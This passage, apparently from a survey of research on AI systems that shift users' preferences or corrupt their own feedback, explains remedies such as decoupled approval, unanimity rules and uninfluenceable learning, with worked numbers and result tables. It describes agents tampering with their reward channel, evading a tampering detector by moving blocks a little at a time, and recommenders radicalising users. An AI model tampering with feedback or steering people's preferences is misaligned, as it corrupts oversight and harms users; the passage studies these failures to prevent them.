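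The same test included a remedy from Krueger and colleagues, which moves learners between separate groups of users so that they can't be rewarded for their own influence. With this remedy, users' preferences drifted more slowly at first because the learners learned more slowly. The preferences later drifted further than they did without any remedy, as the learners became more accurate and showed users more of what they already liked.

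Removing a system's incentive to change people helps only if accidental influence is fairly harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut under random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions. But if the content someone finds most interesting would also radicalise them, a recommender can do harm without any incentive to change anyone. Stability seems hard to show, though one bad example is enough to rule it out.

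### Judging an action the system didn't take

The methods described so far require predicting how people will change. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that instead changes which action receives the feedback. In ordinary training, a system learns from feedback on the action it took, so if that action also corrupted the feedback, training reinforces the corruption.

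Under decoupled approval, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor how much they approve of the other, and learns only from the answer. The supervisor's approval has to reflect an action's long-term consequences, so that the system can maximise approval without planning ahead.

Suppose an honest action deserves an approval of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the supervisor's score in that round. In ordinary training, tampering gets 10 and honesty gets 1. If the system instead takes each action half the time, and separately draws which action to ask the supervisor about, the extra 10 is added in half the rounds whichever action it asks about. Honesty then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so training favours honesty by the correct margin. Uesato and colleagues prove that this works for any policy,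 as long as tampering shifts all scores equally.

Changing someone's preferences usually doesn't shift all scores equally. Suppose users like Bob keep arriving with their original preferences, and the feedback comes after the system has acted. An influenced Bob scores conspiracy theories 200 points higher than before and doing nothing 110 points lower. If the system influences a share p of users, the average scores are

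conspiracy theories: −100 + 200p
doing nothing: 10 − 110p

Conspiracy theories score higher once p exceeds 11/31, or about 35 per cent. A system that starts below that share learns not to influence Bob, and one that starts above it learns to influence everybody. Decoupling still helps, because ordinary training would compare 100 with 10 and favour influence from any starting point.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, and the agent can move the blocks.

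| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows use policy gradients, which directly adjust the probability of each action. Most of the improvement came from approval itself, which removes the reward for creating later opportunities to tamper, but agents trained on approval of their own actions still tampered when they came across the blocks. With Q-learning, decoupling lowered tampering from 26 to 12 per cent. The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time.

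The supervisor in this test was a neural network that had already learned the task from uncorrupted rewards, so it could judge consequences far better than most people. A human judge would also have to read a proposed reply to rate it, and might be persuaded by it just as they might by a reply that was actually sent. The results are therefore stronger evidence about protecting a feedback channel than about protecting a person's preferences.

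### Requiring every version to agree

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that allows influence. A policy is acceptable only if every version of the person that the system could bring about likes it at least as much as inaction:

total reward of the policy by R_θ ≥ total reward of inaction by R_θ, for every reachable θ

Among the acceptable policies, the designer picks one that no other acceptable policy improves on for one version without making another worse off.

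The rule never compares one version's scores with another's. In the earlier example, the changed person added 20 points to everything, but both versions preferred inaction, so the rule selects inaction. The other objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare can all produce policies that some version of the person considers worse than having no system.

The drawback is that one dissenting version of a person can block a policy. The conspiracy theorist version of Bob has a veto even if the system never creates that version. The rule forbids Diana's trainer from nudging her because tired Diana objects. In four of the five examples, only inaction satisfies the rule. The exception is Charlie. The rule allows the assistant to make him anxious enough to drink two units of water, because every version of him agrees that he should drink more. The anxiety makes him worse off, but it lowers all of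 anxious Charlie's scores equally, so it doesn't affect how he compares policies.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no helpful action satisfies the rule, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. The rule also needs more information than the others, because applying it requires knowing how each possible version of a person would score every policy.

### Making the target a fact about the world

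Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the system can only discover its target, not shape it. To meet this condition, the designer has to supply a rule for what the person wants in every possible world, along with probabilities for those worlds and for the answers each would produce. If the designer's model of how questions produce answers is wrong, the system can steer its own conclusions, as in the leading-question example.

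When preferences change, the rule must also specify which preferences to use. It could use the user's preferences at sign-up, which later actions can't alter, but this amounts to freezing them. It could instead use the preferences the user would have today if the system had done nothing. These are also beyond the system's control, but the designer has to estimate what would have happened without the system. Armstrong and colleagues' general method for making a learning process uninfluenceable takes this form. Using the user's actual preferences today, whatever caused them, fails the condition whenever the system can change the user.

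A learner that meets the condition can't influence the target it is learning, but it can still harm the person. For example, nothing an assistant does can change what Derek's ambition was on the day he signed up, yet an assistant that learned it perfectly could still make him miserable.

### What each method has to know

Developers can also limit the learner's influence through its training data. For example, Wei and colleagues mixed reference images into the retraining data in 2026. The table lists this approach with the changes to objectives and feedback.

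| Method | What the designer must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing initial preferences | What the person wanted before the system acted | Ignores later change and can cause lock-in |
| Changing the horizon | When each kind of influence pays off and when its costs appear | Some influence pays at once, and some costs never reach the score |
| Penalising departures from the no-system course | How preferences would have developed, and how they produce choices | The data come from people already influenced |
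| Path-specific objectives | Which parts of the world are delicate, and how they would develop by default | Accidental influence continues |
| Decoupled approval | A judge who can foresee consequences, and that tampering shifts all scores equally | Influence that favours particular actions can still pay |
| Agreement of every version | How every reachable version would score every policy | Often permits only inaction |
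| Uninfluenceable learning | Which fact settles what the person wants, and how answers reflect it | The system may still change the person to reach the target |
| Mixing in reference data | What mix of outputs to aim for | Whoever chooses the data also steers users' tastes |
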